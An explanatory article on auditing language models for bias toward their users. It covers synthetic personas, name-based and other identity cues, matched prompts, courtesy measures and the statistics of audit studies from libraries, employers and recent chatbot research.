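# Auditing language models for bias toward their users: synthetic personas, matched prompts and measures of formality and politeness

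## What is an identity audit of a language model, and where does the method come from?

An identity audit tests whether a language model treats people differently depending on who they appear to be. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly picking a likely next piece, given everything before it; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. The auditor invents users who differ in sex, race or position, sends the model the same kind of request in each user's name, and compares the replies. The method predates language models, and social scientists have long used it to study employers, public offices and libraries. Many of the problems that can arise in a chatbot audit first arose in those studies.

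Take an email to a university library. The writer asks how "Tigers" became the name of Louisiana State University's sports teams, and whether the librarian can point to a book or article about it. The signature is "Malik Robinson", and a line below it gives his role: undergraduate student. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, print this email as a specimen of the thousands they sent to six language models. Now change the signature to "Sarah Chen", leave every other word alone, and send it again. Suppose one reply opens with "Dear Sarah" and the other with "Hello". A single pair cannot show whether the name made the difference, but a large number of replies can. In a follow-up, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, found that Llama-3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released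 in July 2024, wrote "Dear" and the name in 66.1% of its replies to women's names and 48.4% of its replies to men's. (Their emails were not strict pairs. They drew the question, the university and the role at random for each name, so that these balance out on average.)

A prompt is the text that a model receives. In this audit, the prompt consisted of a system prompt followed by the email, which was the user's message. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator of a service writes and the user normally never sees. The one in this audit described the model as a helpful, respectful and honest librarian at Louisiana State University.

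The auditor also chooses a temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The model gives each possible next piece of text a score *z* and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If "Dear" scores one point higher than "Hello", the model picks "Dear" about 2.7 times as often at a temperature of 1, about 4.2 times as often at 0.7 (the setting in both library audits), and practically always as the temperature nears zero. The greeting can therefore differ between runs even when the prompt, including the name, stays the same.

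In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to suggest 5 simple projects for "ece". Sometimes it proposed projects in early childhood education and sometimes in electrical and computer engineering, and the mix differed between a user named Ashley and a user named Anthony. When they changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared. An auditor therefore compares two distributions of replies, and a result for one wording may not hold for another.

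### Bias toward the user, and two meanings of "persona"

Most earlier work on bias in language models concerned the people a model describes or ranks, such as whether it links nurses with women or prefers some job applicants to others. Eloundou and colleagues call this third-person fairness and distinguish it from first-person fairness, which is fairness toward the user. They study the latter because people use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. One conversation can raise both issues, as when a user named Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for someone named Emily. An identity audit, in the sense used here, tests whether Lakisha gets as good a draft, in as courteous a tone, as another user would.

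Researchers use the word "persona" for two different things. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 of "synthetic patron personas", meaning the invented people who sign the emails, and in the 2026 paper of a "librarian persona", meaning the role that the system prompt gives the model. A synthetic user is an invented person in whose name a prompt is sent, and an assigned persona is an identity that the model is told to play. The Tigers email involves both, with Malik Robinson as the synthetic user and the Louisiana State librarian as the assigned persona, but only the synthetic user varies in the comparison that matters. An experiment that told the model to answer *as* Malik Robinson would measure how the model imitates a young man with that name, not how it treats him.

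### Audits of employers and librarians

The best-known precursor of these audits is a 2004 experiment on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a typically white or typically African-American name. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 15 for an applicant with an African-American name. Improving a résumé also increased callbacks more for white names. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the employers or résumés should differ systematically between the two groups, so the gap in callbacks can be attributed to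 the names.

Two years later, Shachaf and Horowitz (2006) brought the design to libraries in *Beneath the Wires*. In autumn 2005 they emailed the reference desks of 23 North American research libraries once a week for six weeks, 138 emails in all, under six names. One question was how a university's teams got their name, which Wang and colleagues reused almost word for word in their Tigers email.

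Shachaf and Horowitz also coded courtesy, by counting the replies that contained certain forms of address:

| Out of 23 emails, replies with | Mary Anderson | Moshe Cohen | Latoya Johnson | Ahmed Ibrahim | Rosa Manuz | Chang Su |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a greeting | 13 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| the user's first name | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| an honorific such as "Ms." | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
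| a thank-you | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Ahmed Ibrahim comes last, or joint last, in every row, but the differences in greetings and first names were not statistically significant. The usual check is the p-value, the probability of getting differences at least as large as the observed ones if the names made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 0.05. Shachaf and Horowitz calculated a p-value of 0.929 for the greetings, which means that librarians who paid no attention to names would produce a spread at least this wide about 93 times in 100. For first names, the p-value was 0.655. The counts of honorifics and thank-yous were too small to test.

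Only response time differed significantly (p = 0.025), with Ahmed Ibrahim and Latoya Johnson waiting longest on average. But the researchers sent all the emails from each name in a single week, to all 23 libraries, so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of the week. The emails from Latoya Johnson and Mary Anderson also went out at a weekend, and a few replies that took weeks raised the averages. Even so, *Are virtual reference services color blind?* (2006), the journal article on the experiment, concluded that librarians gave African Americans and Arabs a lower quality of service, and later writers often cite the study for that conclusion. In *Virtual Racism Rears its Head*, a review of the article, Furlan (2007) objected that the sample was small, that nobody had checked which ethnicity readers inferred from the names, and that the article left unclear whether the coders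 knew whose reply they were scoring.

Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz (2008) then enlarged their study in *Service Equality in Virtual Reference* and did not reproduce the earlier finding. They analysed 676 emails, including the original 138, and in the new round at academic libraries they had all six names write every week. They found no significant difference in response time or reliability, and concluded that librarians were equally courteous to everyone. However, librarians used Chang Su's first name less often than anyone else's (p = 0.017). The researchers suggest that librarians did not know which of the two names was the first name, since Chinese names traditionally put the surname first. If so, the difference is real but is poor evidence of discourtesy, which counting first names alone would not have shown.

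In 2021 Hamer repeated the 2005 design in England, sending 144 emails to 24 academic libraries under six women's names. Hamer concluded that the Black African user, Ebunoluwa Nweke, got the worst service and the North Asian user, Zhao Jinghua, got the best. Goldstein (2022), in *Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision*, reviewed the study and called the claim of bias premature. Hamer had compared 158 replies, split across six names, on 27 characteristics, and some name has to come last even when librarians treat everyone alike. Goldstein's objection seems right, and it also applies to the 2005 study.

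By contrast, a larger American study found equitable service overall. For *Gender and racial bias in email reference services*, Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu (2023) sent 1,960 emails to 505 public and academic libraries, which occasionally favoured the white woman and, in academic libraries, the Black man. (Wang and colleagues mistakenly attributed Hamer's result to this study in 2025; the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues describes it correctly.) Service may also differ by sex. *Online Service Equality in Public Libraries* (2023), a conference paper from Indiana University, analysed over a thousand replies and found that women received significantly more replies than men, and friendlier ones.

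### Courtesy at a larger scale

The strongest evidence on courtesy comes from *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2017), for which three economists emailed 19,079 local offices across the United States in the spring of 2015. The offices were school districts, libraries, sheriffs, county clerks, county treasurers and job centres. The emails asked for opening hours or other basic information, such as the documents a parent needs to enrol a child. Two of the four senders had distinctively white names (Jake Mueller and Greg Walsh) and two had distinctively Black names (DeShawn Jackson and Tyrone Washington). Each name appeared in the sender field, the text and the signature. Offices answered 71.66% of the emails from white names and 67.96% of those from Black names. In a second wave, the economists added an occupation, estate agent, to every signature,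 because a name can suggest social class as well as race.

They counted a reply as cordial if it addressed the sender by name or contained one of six words: "Hi", "Mr", "Dear", "Hello", "Good" or "Thank". By this count, 73.52% of the replies to white names were cordial, against 67.9% of the replies to Black names. After adjustment for the type of office, the state and other factors, the gap was 6.2 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate) of 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 4.8 to 7.6 points, which is well above zero. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. Replies to the two groups did not differ measurably in length or delay.

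The word list is crude because it counts "Good" wherever the word appears. Cordiality could also be measured only in offices that replied. If the officials least willing to be polite to Black senders never wrote back, the true gap in courtesy is wider than 6 points.

An effect size measures how large a difference is, not whether chance could have produced it. The gap of 6.2 points is an effect size in plain units. Cramér's V measures differences between groups on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the group fully determines the outcome). V was 0.099 for greetings in the 2005 library study, and works out at about 0.06 for cordiality in the figures of Giulietti and colleagues. The smaller effect is the well-established one because it rests on 13,321 replies. The library study had 138 emails and six names, and with a sample like that, chance alone typically produces a V of nearly 0.2.

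The 4,894 libraries in Giulietti and colleagues' sample answered emails under Black names about 4 percentage points less often than emails under white names. In their 2008 study of public libraries, Shachaf and colleagues sent 176 emails under Black names and 176 under white names, and 46 and 48 respectively went unanswered. A 4-point gap would have been about seven emails, which a study of that size could easily miss, so its null result is weak evidence that public librarians treat everyone alike.

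### From offices to models, and two ideas of fairness

Eloundou and colleagues place their method in the tradition of Bertrand and Mullainathan. A model is in some ways easier to audit than a sheriff's office, because it answers almost every email and an auditor can send it thousands of prompts in an afternoon. But the 2015 emails reached thousands of separate offices, so the result describes American local government at that time, while the 2,500 replies from Llama-3.1 8B describe one model under one set of instructions. Its successor may behave differently.

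Auditors of both kinds mostly test group fairness, the principle that outcomes should not differ between groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, where the task determines who counts as similar. A model can satisfy group fairness without satisfying individual fairness. Suppose it greets a random half of women and a random half of men with "Dear" and answers everyone else curtly. It treats the two groups equally, but two undergraduates with the same question may get different treatment. People can also disagree about when a user's role should matter. A professor and an undergraduate may need different help with a literature search, but they are unlikely to need different help with the origin of a team's name. Equal service also involves more than equal wording. Wang and colleagues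 describe their 2026 test as a first screen because two replies with much the same vocabulary can still differ in accuracy or depth.

An audit can support a claim of unequal treatment only if it meets several conditions. The model must infer the identity that the auditor meant to signal, and nothing else in the prompts may differ systematically between the groups. The auditor needs a way to detect differences across many replies, and a measure of tone that captures courtesy or formality, not just the presence of a few words. The difference must be larger than chance would produce, and someone must then judge whether it is unfair.

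## How is a synthetic user given a sex, a race and a role?

A language model cannot see its users, so an auditor has to indicate the user's identity with a cue in the prompt. The cue can be subtle, such as a signature, or explicit, such as "I am a Black man". Cues differ in how clearly they indicate the user's identity, how closely they resemble what real people write, and how much else they change in the prompt.

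### The kinds of cue

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several cues by sending three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In one medical question, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The table shows how an auditor could attach an identity to this question. The last three rows follow the paper's examples, and the signature and role tag come from the library audits.

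| Cue | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Signed name | the question, then "Best regards, Malik Robinson" |
| Stated label | "I am a Black man", then the question |
| Role tag | the question, then "User type: Undergraduate student" in brackets |
| Memory note | a note reading "User name is Tyrone", then the question |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", then the rest of the question |
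| Earlier conversation | an exchange about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power, then the question |

A signature suits email, where people usually sign their messages, and the auditor can change it without changing the request. However, the model may not associate the name with the group the auditor intended, and it may also associate the name with other things.

Few people sign their messages in a chat window, so a memory note is a more natural way to identify the user. Some chatbots store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. Eloundou and colleagues used such notes to tell ChatGPT a user's name, and Tonneau and colleagues copied the format. The request stays the same word for word, but the results may not apply to a service that stores its notes differently or keeps none.

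A stated label makes the user's sex, race or role explicit. But people rarely mention their race when they ask about unpaid overtime, and someone who does presumably thinks it matters, so a model could reasonably take it into account. The label may also reveal that the prompt is a test. Tonneau and colleagues put their labels in the memory note, in the third person ("User is a Black male"), so the user is not the one who brings up race.

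A role tag is just as explicit, and it is realistic if the library's contact form or login system adds the user's status to each message. It is less realistic in the 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, who extended their test to public libraries but kept the same six university roles. Someone asking a California county library how to scan a form could therefore carry the tag "Faculty". The library audits stated every user's role outright but only hinted at race through a surname. This difference in cues may explain some of why the 2025 audit found much larger differences by role than by race, so the result may not show how strongly each attribute affects the model's responses.

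Using dialect as a cue changes the wording of the request itself. Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, translate their prompts into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the results. The cue is realistic because many people write as they speak. But a model that answers differently may be reacting to informality or unfamiliar grammar rather than race. Tonneau and colleagues also note that not all speakers of the dialect are Black and not all Black Americans speak it. Their translations did not indicate the user's sex.

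Earlier conversations are the most lifelike cue and the hardest to control. Tonneau and colleagues took conversations from two collections of real exchanges between Americans and language models. They sorted them into sets of four, with one conversation each from a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. In one collection, different people had started from the same opening message, which kept the topic roughly constant. But the conversations still differ after that message, so a model's later advice may depend on a detail such as the user's Escalade rather than on the user's race or sex.

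Auditors can also combine cues. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) varied the identity of call-centre workers whom a model was grading, so it is a study of third-person fairness. One version changed only the worker's name. Another also added a few Spanish words, or a religious phrase such as "Inshallah". The extra words make the identity clearer, but the transcripts then differ in more than a name.

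### The name recipe in the library audits

Wang and colleagues built their users from two official American lists of names. For each email, their 2025 paper describes these steps:

1. Choose one of twelve groups. Each combines a sex (male or female) with one of six categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and "Two or More Races". The twelve groups end up equal in size.
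2. Draw a first name from the Social Security Administration's records of babies' names from 1880 to 2014, among the names listed for that sex. The more common a name, the higher its chance. Race plays no part.
3. Draw a surname from the Census Bureau's 2010 list, giving every surname the same chance.
4. Draw a racial label for the surname. The list shows what share of each surname's bearers belongs to each category, and these shares set the odds. If the label matches the chosen group, keep the surname. If not, draw again.
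5. Draw one of six roles (alumni, faculty, graduate student, undergraduate student, staff or outside user) and add it in a bracketed tag below the signature.

Suppose the recipe needs a Black woman and step 3 produces the surname Washington. About 87.5% of people with that surname are Black, so step 4 keeps it about seven times in eight. It would keep Olson 1 time in 250. Wang and colleagues give the example of the surname Wang, whose bearers are 95.2% Asian, 2.6% White and 0.3% Black. A user whom the auditors count as Black will therefore occasionally sign as John Wang. They regard this as realistic, since such people exist. However, the model receives only the name, and "John Wang" does not indicate that the user is Black.

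The first name does not indicate a synthetic user's race either. The name "Malik" in the specimen email from Malik Robinson is a coincidence, because the recipe is exactly as likely to give it to a Hispanic or Asian man. Most Americans born between 1880 and 2014 were white, so most synthetic users of every race get first names that are common among white Americans.

An auditor starting today could match both the first name and the surname to the chosen group. In April 2026 the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) announced counts of first names by race and Hispanic origin, as well as by sex. The tables do not show which first names occur with which surnames, so the auditor would still have to pair them at random.

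### How much a surname reveals about race

The recipe's signal can be calculated. Write *p*(*r*|*s*) for the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*. Step 3 gives every surname the same chance, and step 4 keeps it with probability *p*(*r*|*s*). The chance that a user in group *r* ends up with surname *s* is therefore proportional to *p*(*r*|*s*). Averaging *p*(*r*|*s*) over the surnames drawn for the group, with these chances as weights, gives:

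average share = Σ *p*(*r*|*s*)² / Σ *p*(*r*|*s*)

Both sums run over all the surnames on the list. If the average is close to 100%, the surnames identify the group almost perfectly. If it is 30%, then 70% of the people with these surnames belong to other groups.

The example below uses five surnames. Their shares are 2010 census figures, as reproduced in the online table *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*. The two right-hand columns give each surname's chance of being assigned to a Black user, first under the recipe above and then under a variant in which step 3 weights surnames by how many people have them.

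| Surname | Bearers who are Black | Chance, all surnames equally likely in step 3 | Chance, common surnames likelier in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 87.53% | 56.1% | 16.1% |
| Robinson | 44.93% | 28.8% | 24.7% |
| Smith | 23.11% | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Garcia | 0.45% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Nguyen | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When every surname has the same chance of selection, the average Black share among the drawn surnames is 65%. In the variant it is only 39%, because Smith has nearly fourteen times as many bearers as Washington and is drawn much more often.

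The variant matters because Wang and colleagues' two papers differ on step 3. The 2025 paper describes a uniform draw, and the 2026 paper describes a draw in proportion to frequency. For the three models that appear in both papers, the university emails produced the same number of replies with the same average lengths, so the replies are probably the same, in which case one of the descriptions is wrong. Both papers also describe step 4 loosely enough to allow a much worse procedure, in which a mismatch leads to a new label but not a new surname. Black and white users would then get practically the same mix of surnames, so the race labels would mean almost nothing.

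A weak signal makes any difference in treatment look smaller than it is. A model might write "Dear" less often in proportion to the share of a surname's bearers who are Black, with a drop of 10 percentage points between a share of 0% and one of 100%. If the five names on the list are equally likely to be drawn, the average Black share is 33% for white users' surnames and 65% for Black users' surnames, so the auditor would measure a gap of about 3.3 points, not 10. If common surnames are likelier, the averages are 25% and 39%, and the gap shrinks to 1.3 points. The full census list would give different figures because it contains many surnames like Olson that almost no Black Americans bear, but the measured gap would still be too small.

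Surnames also indicate race more reliably for some groups than for others. Hispanic and Asian surnames are often unmistakable. In the same table, 92% of people named Garcia are Hispanic and 96% of people named Nguyen are Asian or Pacific Islander. Among the 300 most common surnames, only Washington, Banks and Jackson belong mostly to Black people. People named Robinson, the surname in the specimen email, are 48.7% White and 44.9% Black, so a reader going by the surname alone would be slightly more likely to guess that Malik Robinson was White.

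Surnames give almost no indication that someone belongs to the "Two or More Races" category. Among the 300 most common surnames, Wong has the highest share of people in this category, at 5.2%, and the average for the five-name list is 2.8%. No model could reliably identify American Indians and Alaska Natives by surnames like these either. The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S* lists Hunt among this group's most common surnames in the 2020 census, but in 2010 only 4.2% of people named Hunt belonged to the group, which had roughly three times as many members named Smith. Some rarer surnames may be more distinctive. Still, these two categories make up a third of the synthetic users, and a finding that a model treats them like everyone else is weak evidence of fairness if the model had little chance of recognising them.

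Sex is much easier to signal than race. According to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026), most first names belong to one sex at least 95% of the time. A few, such as Quinn and Emerson, are split almost evenly, and the recipe can assign them to either sex, but there are too few of them to weaken the signal much. An audit built this way is therefore more likely to detect a difference between men and women than an equally large difference between racial groups.

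### Typical names or distinctive names

Researchers can also use only names that point strongly to one group. Tonneau and colleagues added Social Security data on sex to three published lists that score first names by race. From each list, they kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each of four groups (Black men, Black women, white men and white women). Surnames can also indicate race or ethnicity strongly. The Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) reports that almost 98% of people named Yoder are white, more than 98% of people named Xiong are Asian and more than 96% of people named Barajas are Hispanic.

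The drawback of racially distinctive names is that most people do not have them. By the 2010 figures, more than three times as many Black Americans were named Smith as were named Washington. An audit that uses only distinctive names tests whether the model would treat someone differently if it took that person to be Black. Drawing names as they occur in the population instead measures whether Black users, with the names they actually have, get different treatment because of those names. A model could be biased in the first sense and show almost no gap in the second, since many Black users' names would not reveal their race. Distinctive names are therefore better for detecting bias. If the model has only names to go on, typical names are better for estimating how many users the bias would affect.

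### What else a name signals

A name can also suggest class, age and origin. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to perceive names (such as Jalen and Nia) as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly chose them than names (such as DaShawn and Tanisha) that less educated Black mothers commonly chose. The names that people most readily recognise as Black may therefore also suggest less education. If a model replies more simply or curtly to users with these names, the cause could be race, class or both. Giulietti and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding an occupation to the signature, and an auditor of language models could do the same.

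First names suggest age too. The Census Bureau found little overlap between the most popular names of babies born in 2020 and those of the whole population that year. The library recipe draws names from births since 1880 and assigns roles without regard to the name, so it can produce an undergraduate whose first name was last in fashion a century ago. Such mismatches occur by chance and equally often in every group, so they do not create a false difference between groups, but they make some emails less believable.

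Rarity is a subtler problem, because it can differ systematically between groups. Sixteen per cent of American men have one of the ten most common male names, while just under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female names. If first names are drawn by frequency, women's names will therefore be less common on average than men's, and a model might respond to how familiar a name is. Surnames are drawn uniformly in step 3, so most of them are rare. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* contains 162,253 surnames, and Smith, with 2.4 million bearers, is as likely to be drawn as a surname with 100.

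Surnames may also suggest migration or religion. The Journal lists Pierre and Mohamed, alongside Washington and Jefferson, as typical of Black Americans, but a reader may assume that a user named Mohamed is Muslim or the child of immigrants before assuming that he is Black. Swapping names can also change more than the auditor intends. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues give the example of replacing "Michael" with "Priya" to vary a call-centre worker's sex, which also changes the worker's apparent ethnicity.

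Using many names per group solves part of this. With a single name, as in the 2005 library study, an auditor can't tell whether an effect comes from the group or from that particular name. Using fifty names averages out the quirks of each one, but not a trait that most of them share, such as a suggestion of lower class. To rule that out, the auditor needs to know how people perceive each name and then match the lists on everything except race. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam et al., 2024) reviews these difficulties and argues that researchers have to justify the link between names and social categories rather than assume it.

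### Which groups to compare

The name data also limit which identities an audit can include. Social Security records list each name under male or female, so a recipe based on them has no nonbinary users, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A stated label could fill the gap, since a user can write "I am nonbinary". In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) studied assigned personas, not synthetic users, but they showed that a wider range of identities is possible. They used fifteen combinations of race and gender, including nonbinary and Middle Eastern identities. They dropped both identities when they compared models' answers with a real opinion survey, because the survey data did not cover them.

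The six racial categories are also coarse. The Census Bureau (2023) published 2020 figures for more than 200 new detailed racial and ethnic groups. "Asian or Pacific Islander" puts Patel, Kim and Nguyen together, so the average could hide warmer replies to one and colder replies to another. The census has counted people of Middle Eastern descent as white, so Ahmed Ibrahim, who had the worst results in the courtesy counts of the 2005 library study, would have no separate category in the newer audits. Because "Hispanic" is an alternative to the racial categories in the surname list, someone who is both Black and Hispanic appears only as Hispanic.

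Comparing men with women, and then one race with another, can also miss bias that affects only certain combinations of sex and race. Suppose a model writes "Dear" to 70% of white women and Black men, but to only 50% of Black women and white men. Each sex and each race then averages 60%, so neither comparison shows a difference, although Black women get the greeting 20 percentage points less often than white women. To find such a pattern, the auditor has to treat each combination as a separate group.

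Comparing combinations of sex and race takes a lot of data. Wang and colleagues balanced their twelve combinations but analysed sex and race separately, and in 2026 they cited sample size as a reason. With 2,500 replies per model, each combination has about 208. If around 60% of replies contain "Dear", the standard error of the difference between two combinations is about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the difference between all men and all women. Dividing the replies by role as well leaves 72 combinations with about 35 replies each, and the standard error rises to nearly 12 points.

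## Do different signals of the same identity lead to the same conclusion?

Auditors usually pick one cue and describe the result as the model's behaviour toward a group, such as Black users. This generalization is justified only if another cue for the same group would produce the same result. Tonneau and colleagues tested that assumption with their 14.8 million prompts.

The researchers took 501 questions about health, pay and the law and varied the symptoms, jobs and places to make 14,440 requests. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex, so they could count any difference between groups as bias. They sent each request without any cue to the user's identity, and then with names, labels, earlier conversations or dialect as cues. The models were Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B (a small, fully open-source model) and a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

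### Measuring whether two cues have the same effect

For each request, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one, counting "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and salaries in dollars. This gave each cue a list of changes, one per request. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the lists for two cues and averaged the correlations over the three models. A correlation of 1 means the changes rise and fall together perfectly from request to request, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

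The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Change in recommended salary | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black user, signalled by name | +$300 | −$100 | +$100 |
| White user, signalled by name | +$200 | −$200 | $0 |
| Black user, signalled by dialect | $0 | −$300 | +$300 |

The correlation is 1 between the first two rows and 0.5 between the first and third. In this example, the pattern of answers depends more on the cue than on the group. The real results looked similar. The changes for Black and white users under a single cue had an average correlation of about 0.98. The average was about 0.66 for users of the same race under different types of cue.

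The three lists of names gave almost identical results (a correlation of about 0.99), although they had few names in common. Results from names and stated labels had a correlation of about 0.84. Results from earlier conversations had a correlation of only about 0.7 with those from the other types of cue, which is unsurprising because the conversations made the prompt four to seven times as long. Dialect had the lowest correlation, at about 0.49.

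Dialect's correlation is probably low partly because single replies vary randomly. Each request had only one translation into dialect, so GPT-5.2's "average" for dialect was a single reply, while its average for the Black names on one list came from 100 replies.

A high correlation does not rule out bias either. In the invented example, the model recommends $100 more to the Black user than to the white user on every request, but the correlation is 1. To find gaps like this, Tonneau and colleagues also had to compare the average answers.

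### When the direction of bias changes

The comparison divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. A ratio above 1 means that Black users more often heard "yes" or got a higher salary figure. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue put the ratio above 1 and another put it below 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Comparing women with men also produced reversals in eight of the nine combinations.

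Most of these gaps were small. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratios ranged from 0.999 to 1.018, which on a $90,000 salary means between $90 less and $1,620 more for Black users. The rule for counting reversals was also generous, because it required the two cues to differ from each other but did not require each to differ from 1. Llama's legal advice counted as a reversal with ratios between 0.950 and 1.000, where one cue suggested a bias against Black users and another suggested almost none. This is not evidence of two opposite biases, but it is still a serious disagreement for an auditor who uses only one of the two cues.

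Tonneau and colleagues then asked how often an auditor using a single cue would get the direction wrong, counting the majority of cues as correct. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. Dialect disagreed with the majority on race in six of the nine combinations and earlier conversations in five, while names rarely did. But three of the seven sources of cues were lists of names, which nearly always agree with one another, so the majority was more likely to match the names. The figures therefore measure how unstable the conclusions are, but do not establish that names give the correct one.

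### Did the model register the identity?

Different cues can lead to different conclusions if a model misses some of them. To test whether models picked up the cues (a manipulation check), Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the same prompts again and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or Unknown. They told the model that most of the prompts contained a demographic signal and that it should make its best guess even when the signal was weak. The table gives the share of prompts from Black synthetic users that each model classified as Black.

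| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| First name (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | 0.0% |
| Earlier conversation (range over two collections) | 0.1–1.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The models were poor at inferring race from names, even though Tonneau and colleagues kept only names with the strongest racial associations. They did best on the list with names such as Jamarion and Shameka, and worse on one that includes Jamal and Lakisha but also Byron and Naomi. Without any cue, Llama and OLMo2 classified nearly everyone as White, and GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown".

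The check probably understates what the models picked up. If a name raises the probability that a user is Black from 13% to 40%, "White" is still the best single guess, so the answer doesn't show that the name changed the probability. Llama's errors suggest that it did extract some information from names, since on the list where it did best, it classified about 11% of Black users as Black but under 2% of white users as Black.

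Weak cues, such as ambiguous surnames, shrink the measured gap, so a null result may mean only that the model did not recognize the identity. Suppose Llama writes "Dear" 10 percentage points less often to users it would classify as Black, and otherwise treats everyone alike. If it would classify 11% of one group and 2% of the other as Black, the auditor would measure a gap of about 0.9 points. The library audit included Llama and signalled race only by surname. In an audit of that size, the standard error of the difference between two racial groups is about 3.4 points, so the auditor would almost certainly miss the bias.

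Recent audits of decisions about people have the same problem. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge job applicants, borrowers and patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When they planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings, their analysis reliably detected the larger ones. This confirms that the statistics worked, but not that the models connected the names with race. They acknowledge that they did not measure this recognition and that weak recognition could have shrunk the differences. On another list of names from the same database, GPT-5.2 recognised only 8.6% of Black users, though newer models may do better.

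A null result is more informative when the cue is unmistakable. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and signalled race and sex with either a label or a name. In the larger of its two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction under either cue. Failure to recognise the patient's race could plausibly explain the null result with names, but not the one with labels. However, developers train models to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race, so a label could suppress a difference that a name would reveal. Using both labels and names protects against both problems.

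### What predicts the answer

Tonneau and colleagues then estimated which features of a prompt predicted the model's answer. They compared the race they meant to signal, the race the model named in the manipulation check, and the prompt's reading level. They measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the American school grade a text suits. They compared each request only with other versions of itself, so differences between requests could not distort the result.

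Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the race the model named predicted them in seven. The race the auditors meant to signal mattered less. GPT-5.2 recommended a salary $1,239 higher for a user it classified as Black rather than White, but $238 higher for a user with a Black cue rather than a White one. Each extra grade of reading level lowered its recommendation by $254. Earlier conversations raised the reading level by about five grades, while dialect lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade.

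These are associations, and the estimate for the race that the model named is weakened because the regression did not control for the type of cue. Stated labels made up about 2% of the health prompts, but a much larger share of those in which Llama classified the user as Black. Some of the apparent effect of recognising a Black user could therefore be a reaction to having any label in the prompt. The three factors together also explained little of the variation in answers.

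OLMo2 never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. It recommended salaries about 8% lower for requests in African American English than for the same requests in standard English. So a failed manipulation check does not prove that a group gets equal treatment, because a model can disadvantage people who write in a certain way without making any measurable guess about their race.

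### What earlier conversations carry with them

The questions that Tonneau and colleagues reused come from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). Kearney and colleagues placed each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before every question. They then compared the answers that Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave after conversations with people from different groups. In some applications, the answers for Black and white users, or for women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions.

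That result counts how many questions showed a difference, not how large the difference was. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For health and law, Kearney and colleagues also selected the questions on which each model's answers were least certain, where a small influence is easiest to see. Most of the Black participants in this collection came from Africa, so a difference by ethnicity may partly be a difference by region.

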